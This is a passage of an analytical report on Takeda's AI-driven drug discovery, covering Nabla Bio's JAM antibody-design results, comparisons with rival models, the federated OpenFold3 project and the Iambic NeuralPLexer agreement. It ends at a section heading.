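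Among designs that bound the stand-in, extra rounds raised the share that also bound the real receptor from 3.1% after one round to 65% after six. They did not raise the share of all designs that bound the stand-in. Nabla does not explain this result. One possibility is that the weaker designs bound to features that only the stand-in had.

The May 2025 designs also affected how the receptors behaved. Of 37 antibodies against CXCR4, 34 displaced its natural signalling protein. The best bound more than ten times as tightly as ulocuplumab, a Bristol Myers Squibb antibody that has been through early clinical trials. Of 47 antibodies against CXCR7, 35 blocked its signal and two activated it, as did one from an earlier batch. Nabla knows of no earlier antibody that activates CXCR7.

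Nabla gave JAM the third activator as an example and asked for more like it. Nabla tested 909 of the new designs, and 348 activated the receptor. The strongest was as potent as the natural signalling protein. This took two weeks. The developability results were weaker. None of the activators that Nabla studied in detail met its purity standard, which requires more than 90% of the protein to stay as single molecules. Only 16% of the CXCR4 antibodies and 33% of the CXCR7 antibodies from the main experiment met all of its standards for binding, yield, purity and stickiness.

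### JAM-2

Nabla published its JAM-2 results about a month after the Takeda agreement, though the announcement of the agreement had already mentioned "double-digit success rates". The main test covered 16 soluble proteins, none of which closely resembled a protein in any antibody complex that was public when Nabla trained the model. JAM-2 may still have learned from structures showing the targets alone.

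For each target, Nabla made 45 designs as full-length antibodies and 45 as VHHs. A VHH is a single binding domain of the kind found in llamas, and it has three loops instead of six. Nabla attached each VHH to an antibody's tail, the Fc region, so that the finished molecule had two identical arms.

On average, 39% of the VHH designs and 18% of the full-length antibodies bound their targets. Each format failed on some targets, but every target had at least one design that bound it. JAM-2 produced a picomolar binder (a Kd below one nanomolar) for 2 of the 16 targets and single-digit nanomolar binders for 7. Four people completed the experiment, which covered 1,440 designs, in under four weeks. The experiment is the best evidence that JAM-2 can deliver the first item in the Takeda agreement, antibodies for several targets in parallel.

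Nabla chose the 16 targets because a competitor, Chai Discovery, had already tried them with its model, Chai-2. Chai had designed VHHs for seven of the targets. JAM-2's VHHs bound six of these, and Chai-2's bound three. For the other nine targets, Chai's designs had used both chains. JAM-2's full-length antibodies bound five of these, and Chai-2's designs bound four.

Comparing JAM-2's perfect score across the 16 targets with Chai-2's results makes JAM-2 look better than it should, because Nabla made both formats for every target and counted a success in either one. Nabla also ran its own experiments for JAM-2 but took Chai's results from a different laboratory that used different tests.

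The test design matters because a molecule with two arms can stay attached to a surface even when each arm binds weakly. Nabla raises this issue with the one VHH target that Chai-2 hit and JAM-2 missed, where Chai had used an artificially paired version of the protein. But Nabla's own yes-or-no test exposed two-armed antibodies to a surface coated with the target, which could also have made some weak binders look like hits. Nabla measured binding strength separately, under conditions meant to avoid this effect, so the Kd figures are more reliable than the hit rates.

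#### Choosing the epitope

A second experiment tested whether JAM-2 can design proteins that bind to a chosen site, or epitope, on a target. Nabla picked 20 epitopes on each of ten targets and made about 600 VHH designs for each epitope, or roughly 120,000 in total. It screened them on the surface of yeast cells. For half of the targets, JAM-2 produced binders to between 30% and 70% of the chosen epitopes. Binders were easier to design for water-repelling epitopes than for highly polar ones.

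These ten targets were more familiar than the 16 in the first test. They include TNF-alpha, interleukin-6 and PD-L1, for which companies already sell antibodies. The model might have learned from those drugs, but it did not simply copy them. Of the 193 better binders from the two experiments, 185 differed by more than 10% from their closest match in a database of over three billion sequences.

Choosing the epitope could help Takeda when biologists know which target to block but not which part of it. A team could test antibodies against a dozen sites on the target and see which have the right effect.

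#### GPCRs without the stand-in

JAM-2's hit rates were high enough for Nabla to stop using soluble stand-ins for the receptors and test every GPCR design directly on living cells. Of 736 designs against CXCR4, 86 bound (11.7%), and of 728 against CXCR7, 28 bound (3.8%). The tightest binders had Kds of 1.4 nanomolar for CXCR4 and 23 nanomolar for CXCR7. Nabla says it kept all earlier data on these two receptors out of JAM-2's training.

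For CXCR7, JAM-2's hit rate was about 760 times that of the first JAM, although the ratio is approximate because the method changed. But the best JAM-2 antibody for that receptor was weaker than the best from May 2025, which came from a pool almost 150 times as large. Nabla did not test whether the JAM-2 designs block or activate the receptors.

The larger uncertainty is whether the results extend to other kinds of targets. CXCR4 and CXCR7 are closely related, and Nabla has not published results for any other GPCR. Takeda's hard targets may include quite different receptors, as well as ion channels and transporters. In its May 2025 report, Nabla said it was still working on ion channels and transporters.

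#### Developability

Nabla also tested whether the antibodies from the first two JAM-2 experiments would be practical to make. Cells had to produce at least half as much of each design as of trastuzumab, an established breast cancer antibody, and at least 90% of it had to stay as single molecules. Each design also had to be less water-repellent than the antibody sirukumab and less prone to stick to unrelated material than the antibody bococizumab. 57% of the designs passed all four tests.

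That is a strong result for unoptimised molecules. But the stickiness test was lenient, since Nabla itself uses bococizumab as an example of a very sticky antibody. Nabla also ran some tests on far fewer designs than others, measuring yield for 923 but water repellence for only 311. It left out the GPCR antibodies, which had done worse in May.

None of these tests shows how a patient's immune system would react. Patients can develop antibodies against a protein drug that stop it from working or cause side effects. JAM-2's designs resemble human antibodies about as closely as antibodies already in trials do, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. In its October announcement, Nabla mentioned low immune reactions in monkeys but gave no figures.

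#### Multispecifics

There is less public evidence for multispecifics, although the Takeda agreement names them. Nabla Bio's *Where Drug Discovery Becomes Design* describes a process that starts with working binding domains. JAM then proposes ways to link them so that each still binds and the whole molecule does not misfold or clump. The page gives no success rates. In the JAM-2 report, Nabla argues that its designs should fit easily into multispecifics because they kept working in two different formats, but it built no multispecifics for that study.

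In a later project, Nabla used JAM-2 to design antibodies that direct the immune system's T cells to cancer cells with a mutated form of the protein KRAS. KRAS is inside the cell, where antibodies cannot normally reach it, but cells display fragments of their proteins on the surface. The antibodies bind to a displayed fragment with the mutation but not to the normal version, which differs by one amino acid. If this approach works in patients, it would open some targets inside cells to protein drugs.

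### How rival models compare

JAM is one of many systems that can now design antibodies. In *How to Design Antibodies*, Naughton writes that no tool could do this reliably a year earlier. Naughton lists Nabla, Chai Discovery, Latent Labs and Isomorphic Labs among the companies with high success rates, and adds that two free, open-source tools, BoltzGen and Germinal, perform about as well.

Academic work has established that AI models can design antibodies that bind their targets. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an open method whose first designs bound fairly weakly, with Kds of tens to hundreds of nanomolar. The researchers then evolved some of them in the laboratory to bind more tightly, with single-digit nanomolar Kds. They also used cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, to show that two antibodies bound in the intended position.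 In one of them, all six loops had the shape the model had predicted. *Efficient generation of epitope-targeted de novo antibodies with Germinal* reports antibodies with nanomolar Kds, found by testing small numbers of designs.

Hit rates from different groups are hard to compare because each group counts from a different starting point. JAM-2's 39% hit rate for VHHs comes from testing all 45 designs that Nabla made for each target. In *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target*, 46 of 116 designs (39.7%) gave reliable binding measurements, but those 116 had already passed a yeast screen of 100,000 designs. JAM-2's figure is therefore much more impressive. The best antibody in the other study still had a Kd of 0.66 nanomolar, against a target with no experimental structure and no known antibody, so a large screen can make up for a less accurate model. Amazon,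 which hosts that paper, published three papers on antibody design in September 2026, including a benchmark of models that predict binding (Trang 2026, *Advancing AI for biology*).

Latent Labs has published more on immune reactions than Nabla has. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports tests on samples from human donors, which the company says are the first for any de novo antibody. This is still laboratory evidence, but it is a more direct indication of whether an antibody will cause an immune reaction in patients than a comparison of sequences.

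Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models have also designed proteins to bind 15 targets, with no human input into the design decisions, according to *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* (Pinching, 2026). Two outside companies, Twist Bioscience and Adaptyv Bio, confirmed 1,320 binders. Many designed binders are simpler than antibodies and would need more work to become drugs. But the measurements came from other laboratories, unlike those for Nabla's main JAM-2 results.

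Open models have continued to improve since Takeda signed the agreement. In May 2026 Biohub released free models that it says can design binders strong enough for use in drugs (Biohub, 2026). In October the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chipmaker NVIDIA released *RFD4-Proteina*, with its code and laboratory tests. UW Medicine says the model outperforms its predecessors on difficult design problems (*Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*, 2026).

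Takeda could run such tools itself, so finding a binder for an ordinary soluble target is probably becoming less valuable. Nabla's advantage more likely lies in membrane proteins, developability and a laboratory that can test designs within weeks. Investors still expect closed models to make money. Chai Discovery raised $400 million in July 2026 as large drugmakers took up its antibodies (Dotson, 2026, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*).

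### Outside checks and human trials

Several independent groups have shown that a model can design an antibody for a chosen epitope, but the evidence for JAM comes almost entirely from Nabla. The company says it made all the measurements in the JAM-2 report in its own laboratory. No outside group has published a replication of the hit rates, GPCR results or developability tests.

In the best outside check of JAM-2's designs, the contract laboratory NanoImaging Services used cryo-electron microscopy to determine the structure of one KRAS antibody design bound to its target. JAM-2 had worked from the target's sequence alone. The laboratory's *Cryo-EM Validates an AI-Designed Antibody* reports that the structure differed from JAM-2's prediction by an average of 0.93 ångströms, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The mutated amino acid sat in a pocket on the antibody, as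 intended, which explains how the antibody distinguishes between the two versions of KRAS.

This confirms that JAM-2 can place an antibody very accurately, but it doesn't show how often the model does so, because the laboratory examined only one design, Nabla's lead. The laboratory also worked with Nabla as a partner.

A blinded contest would be more informative because it addresses the main weakness of company reports, in which the developer chooses the targets, runs the tests and decides what to publish. *Nature Biotechnology* published the results of one such contest, AIntibody, in August 2026. Aureka (2026), the winner, says in its own press release that its AI design beat the best antibody found by experiment.

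As of December 2026, neither Nabla nor Takeda has announced a human trial of a protein designed with JAM. In October 2025, Nabla expected the first human data within one to two years, or by October 2027 at the latest. PharmaCompass, a drug industry database, lists the Takeda collaboration at the discovery stage and names no drug. Another of Nabla's partners could also run the first trial, and might not mention that JAM was used in the design.

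Some competitors are further ahead. In 2025, Absci gave the first volunteers ABS-101, its antibody for inflammatory bowel disease, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Absci doses first participants in Phase 1 trial of AI-designed antibody*. Generate:Biomedicines has completed and published a Phase I study of GB-0669, an antibody against SARS-CoV-2. It has since deprioritized its own development of the drug, according to the company's *Designing Beyond Viral Evolution*.

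## January 2026: the decision to use AI in all discovery work

Takeda is using AI in all its drug discovery work and redesigning its research workflows around it. Andy Plump, the company's head of research and development, discussed the change in an interview at the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco in January 2026. Fierce Biotech's *JPM26* (2026), which reports the interview, calls the new workflows "AI-native", as opposed to those that use AI as an add-on.

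A month earlier, around the time of the first Phase 3 results for zasocitinib, Plump had told Reuters that Takeda planned to make AI a core part of how it finds drugs, according to World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients*. In the January interview he gave no deadline or budget and did not define what makes a programme "AI-native". The term might cover both a programme in which a chemist checks solubility with a prediction tool and one that starts from a generated molecule, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when Takeda has reached its goal.

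Takeda's discovery work also covers fewer types of drug than it once did. The company cut the number from more than ten to four in its 2024 restructuring, then dropped one of the four, cell therapy, in autumn 2025. That left small molecules, protein drugs and antibody–drug conjugates, which are antibodies with a small-molecule drug attached. Design models exist for both small molecules and antibodies, the two parts of a conjugate, so using AI in all discovery work is a more realistic goal than it was before the cuts.

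By January 2026, Takeda had used AI for years. Its joint programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ran from 2020 to 2024, produced 16 publications, a patent and nearly two dozen completed projects, according to MIT (2024). In a 2024 overview of its AI work, Takeda listed two uses in discovery: finding targets faster and automating access to data. It did not list molecule design, which is the main purpose of the agreements with Nabla and Iambic.

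Plump's expectations had also changed. In October 2023 he said, in Demy-Colton's *Seema Kumar Interviews Andy Plump at BioFuture 2023* (2023), that nobody would be able to click a button on a computer and receive a molecule, "certainly not in my lifetime". He praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but expected clinical trials to change more than any other part of the business over the next three to five years. Takeda was already working with Nabla then.

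Plump reportedly also said that companies that fully integrate AI into drug development will be the "winners over the next five years". BriefGlance's *Takeda Bets $1.7B on Iambic's AI to Reinvent Drug Discovery*, an article about the February 2026 agreement, dates the remark only as "previously" and names no occasion. The quotation is not in the Fierce Biotech interview, so its wording and the start of the five years are uncertain. Because drug development is slow, a company could win within five years by having more or better candidates in trials, but is unlikely to do so through sales of drugs that AI helped to design from the beginning.

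### The antibody that clumped

Plump's main reason for the change was Takeda's experience with one antibody, which it had not yet tested in people. Takeda has not named the antibody or its target. When the company tried to make the antibody on a larger scale, the molecules clumped together. Neither altering the antibody nor changing its formulation worked, and Takeda was about to end the project.

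Takeda then asked Nabla for a new molecule that would treat the same condition without clumping. Nabla sent back several designs, Takeda made them, and, in Plump's words, "voilà, it worked". He told Fierce Biotech that Takeda had concluded that it could "never in a million years" have found the answer by traditional methods.

Antibodies usually clump because patches on their surfaces, often ones that repel water, stick to each other. Manufacturing can make this worse because it concentrates the protein and puts it through pumps, filters and changes in acidity. A new formulation changes only the liquid around the protein. Changing the protein itself can remove the sticky patch, but if the patch is in the loops that bind the target, the antibody may stop working. A design model can help because it can change many amino acids at once and search for combinations that keep the binding but remove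 the stickiness.

Neither company has published the old or new sequence, so outsiders do not know how many amino acids Nabla changed or whether it kept the original binding loops. Nabla's system, JAM, can keep or change them. Plump did not say how long the work took. Nabla usually takes three to four weeks to go from design to laboratory test, but that is a poor guide here because Takeda made these designs itself and would have had to check that they could survive manufacturing.

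SDD Wiki's *Andy Plump*, which has unsigned notes from a 2026 conference talk by Plump, gives more detail that Takeda has not confirmed. According to the notes, the antibody was for generalized myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the junctions between nerves and muscles and causes weakness. Besides clumping, the antibody was reportedly unstable and had a low yield, and Takeda went to Nabla after "years of conventional engineering". The notes also describe the biology as strong. If that is right, only the molecule was holding the project back, and a design model is better suited to fixing a molecule than to fixing a poor choice of target, which is behind many Phase II failures.

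The case is good evidence that a redesign can rescue an antibody after an experienced company has run out of ideas, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Plump chose it because it succeeded, and he acknowledged that the situation was somewhat rare and that he does not expect the same result every time. Takeda has not said how many other problems it gave Nabla or how many of those Nabla solved.

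"Never in a million years" is also a judgement, and Takeda ran no comparison to test it. The company could have gone back to animals or screening libraries to look for a different antibody against the same target, which might have taken longer but could have worked. Plump gave no measurements of the new molecule's clumping, yield or binding, and there are no results in patients.

As one reason to use AI more widely, Plump said drug companies fail so often that when they find a method that works, they stick to it. He does not want Takeda to miss opportunities that way. This argument is strong for a project that is about to end, because a few designs cost little and even a low chance of success is worth taking. In a project that is going well, a new workflow has to find better molecules than the existing one, or find them sooner, and the antibody does not test whether it can. The antibody is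 also not direct evidence about small molecules, which need different models.

### AIRx and the automated laboratories

Takeda is trying out the new way of working in a separate group, the AI Research Accelerator (AIRx). Takeda's recruitment page for AIRx describes it as an incubator inside the research organisation, modelled on biotechnology companies that have used AI from the start. Its teams are in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Shonan, Japan. Hans Bitter, head of computational sciences, and Jim Johnston, head of drug discovery for gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, lead the group.

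AIRx teams are small groups of senior staff working on real drug programmes. They can decide themselves whether to continue, change or stop a programme, while large companies normally send such decisions through committees. Takeda is hiring medicinal chemists, machine-learning scientists, programme leaders, and biologists who have already taken several drugs to an IND. It wants chemists who have worked in "fully externalized" design-make-test-analyze cycles, in which outside laboratories make and test the compounds.

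Outsourcing lets AIRx start without waiting for Takeda to modernise its own laboratories, but AIRx will therefore do little to test those laboratories. Takeda still controls what the contractors measure. It advertised for a *Senior Director, AIRx Biochemistry* to design and take responsibility for the series of laboratory tests for all AIRx programmes.

The rest of the research organisation is changing more gradually. On its *Labs of Tomorrow* page, Takeda describes four kinds of work:

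- In neuroscience, Daria Prilutsky's team combines genetic and other molecular data, biomarkers and published papers to choose targets and decide which patients a drug might suit.
- Yves Fomekong Nanfack's team builds models that design and screen both small molecules and protein drugs, including AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves.
- Hilary Ranson's mass spectrometry laboratory catches false positives, which are compounds that look active in a test but are not.
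- Sangram Parelkar's group analyses the results of automated cell tests as they arrive, to help teams decide whether to continue with a compound.

Takeda is also planning a laboratory in Cambridge that will be "AI-driven by default" and the largest in the city, according to SDD Wiki's *Takeda*, another page of the conference notes.

None of this comes with before-and-after figures. Prilutsky says that work that used to take months or more now takes weeks. This is plausible for tasks such as combining datasets and reading papers, but it is one manager's estimate on a recruiting page. It also concerns analysis, and the laboratory work that follows may take as long as before. Takeda says it is shortening its design-make-test-analyze cycles but doesn't say how long they were or are now. AIRx has not announced a candidate.

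Fomekong Nanfack says the team's goal is to get molecules to patients, and that it does not "optimize for model accuracy." That is the right final goal, because an accurate model is useless if it predicts the wrong thing. But it takes years to find out whether a molecule reaches patients, so Takeda also needs measures that show progress sooner. It could use the number of compounds that chemists make for each candidate, the days each cycle takes and the share of projects that reach an IND, but it does not publish any of these figures.

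### The model trained on five companies' data

The best measured result from Takeda's AI work comes from a project it shares with competitors, the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative. Apheris, a Berlin software company, runs the project, which began in March 2025 as part of the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network of drug companies. Takeda, Bristol Myers Squibb and the British company Astex joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in the project on 1 October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

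OpenFold3 is a co-folding model, meaning it predicts the structure of protein–ligand complexes. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University is developing it as an open version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

Such models have had little suitable data to learn from. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have many more of these because they routinely determine how their compounds sit in a target. The structures reveal what a company is working on, so companies keep them secret. The five companies together contributed 20,167 structures, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, roughly tripling the number of drug-relevant structures available for training.

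#### How the data stay private

The project uses federated learning, in which the model goes to the data and the data stay where they are. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains the procedure:

1. The companies agree on a common format and quality standard, and each prepares its own structures to match.
2. Each company trains a copy of OpenFold3 on those structures, inside its own secure computing environment.
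3. After every ten training steps, each company sends an update of about two gigabytes to a central server. The update contains changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and no structures.
4. The server combines the five updates into one new version and sends it back, and the companies continue from there.

The combination in step 4 is a weighted average:

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃ + a₄W₄ + a₅W₅

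Here W₁ to W₅ are the five companies' versions of the parameters, and the weights a₁ to a₅ add up to 1. All five companies have to finish a round before the next can start. Apheris chose this arrangement so that a company with faster computers would not have more influence on the model, though it means the faster companies have to wait for the slowest. Training used 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, 16 for each company, for close to a month.

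A model's parameters can still carry traces of its training data, so the team tried to reconstruct training structures from the finished model and to work out whether a particular compound had been in the data. It found no leak that an attacker could use, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 网易 that draws on reporting by *Nature*. To confirm that a compound was in the data, an attacker would already need its full experimental structure. The tests do not rule out a more sophisticated attack.

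#### What the private data added

The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. Each company chose projects that the other four were unlikely to have worked on, so that similar compounds in a competitor's training data would not inflate the model's score.

They used two measures. The first compares distances between neighbouring atoms where the small molecule meets the protein, and counts a prediction as good if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. The second lines up the predicted and real binding pockets and calculates how far the small molecule's atoms are from their true positions:

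RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Each d is the distance between an atom's predicted and true position, and N is the number of atoms. A prediction counts as correct if the result is at most 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

| Model | Good fit where the two molecules meet | Small molecule in the correct position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
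| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| The five companies' shared model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

With about 1,000 structures, chance would move these figures by around three percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many structures come from the same projects. Chance therefore can't explain the lead of 10 to 11 points over Boltz-2. A version of OpenFold3 that the team trained only on newer public structures did clearly worse, so much of the gain comes from the private data. The shared model also beat every version trained on a single company's data, which means Takeda got a better model than it could have trained from the same starting point with only its own structures.

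The results also show that these models are still often wrong. On a well-known public benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of small molecules correctly, and Boltz-2 does about as well. On the companies' structures, Boltz-2's success rate was less than half that, and even the shared model placed most molecules incorrectly. A chemist who relies on a predicted structure still needs to confirm it by experiment.

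Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the structures are secret. Apheris, which published the results, sells the software behind the project. The team has not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest models. However, according to 网易, Gabriele Corso, chief executive of the company behind Boltz-2, told reporters that he had seen clear improvements when his company trained models on drug companies' private data.

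In a test on 443 multi-protein complexes, 62.6% of the model's predictions of the interface between two proteins were good, compared with about 40% for the public models, although nobody had trained it for this task. The gain may matter for Takeda's protein drugs because an antibody bound to its target is also a pair of proteins. However, the reported figure does not separate antibodies from other complexes, which are often easier to predict.

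When Takeda joined, Bitter described OpenFold3 as a tool for predicting how strongly molecules bind. The published tests measure how well it predicts a molecule's position, but a molecule can sit in the right place and still bind weakly. A second project, AISB Bind, is training a model to predict binding strength. Apheris lists AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson as the project's founding partners, but not Takeda, and doesn't explain why.

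The five companies own the finished model. Before training began, the network had no plans to release it to anyone else, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. This gives Takeda an advantage over companies outside the project, but not over the other four owners. Takeda has not said whether the model has changed any of its drug programmes.

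### Rebuilding the house while living in it

In June 2026 Takeda's chief scientific officer, Chris Arendt, gave a more sober account of the change in an interview at a conference in Seattle. BioCentury published the interview as *This AI moment: Two steps forward and one step back* (2026). Arendt compared the work to gutting an old house and replacing its plumbing and wiring while the family still lives there. Unlike a new company built around AI, Takeda has to keep its existing drug programmes going during the change.

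Much of the difficulty is in getting data into a form that models can use. Arendt wants every instrument in Takeda's laboratories connected to its data systems, and the company will have to retrofit some of the instruments. The closed loop Takeda hopes for depends on these connections. If a machine saves its results in a file that only one group can read, somebody has to copy and label them by hand before a model can learn from them, and people are most likely to skip failed experiments. The OpenFold3 project had a similar problem between companies. Its hardest task, harder than training the model, was getting five sets of structure files into the same format.

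Purchasing is another obstacle. If Takeda takes six months to approve a new supplier, Arendt said, the supplier's technology may be obsolete by the time the work begins. This is not much of an exaggeration, since Nabla's JAM-2 appeared six months after the company's improved results with the first JAM. A long agreement with one supplier avoids repeated approvals but makes it harder to switch when a competitor or a free model overtakes that supplier.

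Enthusiasm for AI also varies across the company. Arendt favours combining endorsement from senior leaders with "sandbox" projects, in which staff can try out tools without putting a drug programme at risk. Plump will retire in June 2027, BioPharma Dive reported, so that endorsement will soon have to come from someone new.

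## February 2026: the Iambic agreement and how its models design small molecules

Takeda and Iambic, a San Diego company that uses AI to design small molecules, announced a multi-year agreement on 9 February 2026. The companies will work together on "a select set" of high-priority drug programmes, initially in oncology and in gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, according to Iambic (2026). Takeda also gets access to NeuralPLexer, Iambic's model for predicting protein–ligand complexes, to use more broadly in its own drug research.

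The joint programmes also use Iambic's other models and its automated laboratory to produce new compounds. With access to NeuralPLexer alone, Takeda's own scientists have to turn the model's predictions into compounds. The announcement does not include the targets or the number of programmes. Neuroscience, the third of Takeda's main research areas, is not on the initial list.

### What Takeda pays

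Takeda pays Iambic an upfront sum, research costs and a technology access fee. Iambic may also earn royalties on sales and success-based payments that "could exceed $1.7 billion". That figure is neither guaranteed nor a maximum. Reuters' *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal* describes the success-based payments as development and commercial milestones, so some of the money depends on a drug reaching the market and selling.

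The February announcement did not state the upfront payment. Iambic disclosed more in October 2026, in the prospectus for its public share offering. IntuitionLabs' *Takeda-Iambic AI Drug Discovery Partnership Analysis* (2026), which summarises the filing, reports that Takeda paid $27 million upfront and agreed to repay Iambic's budgeted internal and external research costs. Takeda's licence covers qualifying compounds and products from the joint research.

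The upfront payment is about 0.6% of Takeda's annual research and development spending. It makes up 1.6% of the upfront payment and headline figure combined. IntuitionLabs lists two similar agreements that Isomorphic Labs signed in January 2024. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront, with up to $1.7 billion in milestones, so the upfront share was 2.6%. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront, with up to $1.2 billion in milestones, so its share was 3.0%. These figures exclude research funding, which could change the comparison.

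Chris Arendt, Takeda's chief scientific officer, said Iambic's platform could make choosing a candidate less risky, improve the probability of success and shorten the time from the start of a project to an IND. The companies could measure any time saved within a few years. Showing a better probability of success would take much longer and require more than a handful of programmes.

### How NeuralPLexer predicts a complex

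NeuralPLexer is a generative model that shows how a small molecule might sit in its target protein. A chemist or another model has to supply the molecule, and NeuralPLexer generates the position of every atom in the molecule and the protein except hydrogen. The resulting structure helps a chemist decide what to change in the molecule next.

Qiao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model*, describe the first version. They worked at the California Institute of Technology, NVIDIA and Entos, as Iambic was then called, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final paper in 2024. The model works in five steps:

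1. The user enters the protein's amino-acid sequence and a graph of the small molecule, which lists its atoms, the bonds between them and their handedness (whether a group of atoms is the left-handed or right-handed version). The program adds a numerical description of the sequence from a protein language model and a draft protein structure from AlphaFold2.
2. A neural network converts the molecular graphs into numbers that describe their chemistry and geometry. The researchers had trained this network on databases with millions of entries on molecular shapes and biological activity.
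3. A second network estimates which patches of the protein each part of the small molecule will touch. It assigns one part at a time and takes the earlier choices into account, because a molecule may be able to bind in several ways.
4. A third network generates the atom positions. It starts from random coordinates and moves the atoms of the protein and the small molecule together, in many small steps, towards a plausible structure.
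5. The model gives each amino acid and each atom of the small molecule a confidence score. Running it again from other random starts produces a set of possible structures.

The fourth step is a diffusion process, the method behind many image generators. Its equation is:

dZ = [−ΘZ − ΣΣᵀs(Z, t)] dt + Σ dW

Z stands for all the atomic coordinates, and s is the direction in which the arrangement becomes more plausible, as learned from known structures. The term dW is a random movement, and Σ sets its size. Time runs backwards, from noise to structure, so dt is negative and the atoms move in the direction of s.

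The model incorporates physics mainly through Θ and Σ, which both contain terms that link chemically neighbouring atoms. As a result, bonded atoms tend to move together, and the protein's overall fold forms before the fine detail. The network also preserves the handedness of the molecules, and rotating the whole complex does not change the prediction. Free energy perturbation, which was used for zasocitinib, calculates the forces between atoms. This model applies geometric rules instead, so it is much faster.

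Moving the protein and the small molecule together is useful because many proteins change shape when a drug binds. Conventional docking usually treats the protein as rigid, and AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape without information about the drug. Qiao and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 13% better than AlphaFold2's on parts of proteins that move substantially on binding.

In a docking test, the first NeuralPLexer was slightly more accurate than DiffDock, an earlier machine-learning method, and much faster. Its top prediction placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of the true position in 39.5% of cases, compared with 38.2% for DiffDock and 28.8% for a pipeline based on more conventional docking. NeuralPLexer took about two seconds of computing time, compared with 40 for DiffDock and 127 for the docking pipeline.

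### What changed in NeuralPLexer3

Iambic trained a second version in October 2023 and extended it to most types of biological structure, according to Iambic's *Transforming Computational Drug Discovery with NeuralPLexer2*. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralPLexer3*, then replaced the diffusion process with a related method called flow matching. The model still turns a starting arrangement into a finished structure, but the atoms now follow a smooth path:

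x₁ = x₀ + ∫₀¹ u(x, t) dt

Here x₀ is the starting arrangement, x₁ is the predicted structure, and u is each atom's velocity at each moment. During training, the researchers take a complex with a known structure, calculate the velocities that would move its atoms from x₀ to that structure (u_target), and adjust the network so that its predicted velocities (u_model) reduce the average of |u_model − u_target|².

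The program also starts from a better arrangement than atoms scattered completely at random. It briefly simulates springs between linked atoms, which pull them into a loose ball with linked atoms already close together. The researchers also relabel interchangeable atoms during training so that the model doesn't learn to swap identical atoms needlessly. Both changes make the paths shorter and straighter, and the model needs only 40 steps to follow them. Afterwards, it lowers the score of any structure in which atoms overlap or the small molecule has the wrong handedness.

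NeuralPLexer3 takes about 30 seconds to make a prediction on one NVIDIA L40S chip, according to a longer preprint by Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2024). They put AlphaFold 3's time at about six minutes on a different chip, the A100. At those speeds, a chemist could make predictions for 1,000 compounds in a little over eight hours with NeuralPLexer3, or in 100 hours with AlphaFold 3.

#### Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 and docking

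The main test used PoseBusters, a public set of 308 protein–ligand complexes. A prediction passes the first measure if it places the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. To pass the second, it must also be physically possible, with realistic bond lengths and no overlapping atoms. A dash means Qiao and colleagues give no figure.

| Method | What it receives about the protein | Correct position | Correct and physically possible |
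|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPLexer3 | Sequence | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Sequence | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| Vina (docking) | Real structure with a drug bound, and the pocket | 59.7% | – |
| GOLD (docking) | Real structure with a drug bound, and the pocket | 58.1% | – |
| DiffDock | Real structure with a drug bound | 38.0% | – |
| Vina (docking) | Predicted structure, and the pocket | 15.3% | – |

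NeuralPLexer3 and AlphaFold 3 place the small molecule equally well. NeuralPLexer3 scores higher on physical plausibility, but this lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its score, 72.3% to 81.4%, includes AlphaFold 3's result. Speed is therefore a stronger practical reason than accuracy to choose NeuralPLexer3 over AlphaFold 3.

The advantage over docking is clearer. Vina used an experimental structure of the protein with the drug already bound, and its success rate was still 20 points lower. With a predicted structure, its success rate fell to 15.3%. Chemists designing a new compound are often closer to this second situation, since nobody has yet determined the target's structure with that compound bound.

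Qiao and colleagues also tested whether NeuralPLexer3 predicts the right shape for proteins that take different shapes with and without a drug bound. They counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the right shape than to the other one, so choosing at random would succeed about half the time. The model was correct for 69.9% of 5,280 drug-bound cases, and for 72.5% of those in which the protein was a kinase. In a harder comparison of 54 cases, it scored 51.9%, while AlphaFold2-Multimer, which does not account for the drug, scored 29.6%. The researchers did not run AlphaFold 3 on this test.

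These shape changes matter for kinase drugs such as zasocitinib, which works by holding TYK2 in its inactive shape. A model that is right about seven times in ten can suggest which shape a new compound favours, but a team would still want an experimental structure before relying on the prediction.

### Complexes unlike the training data

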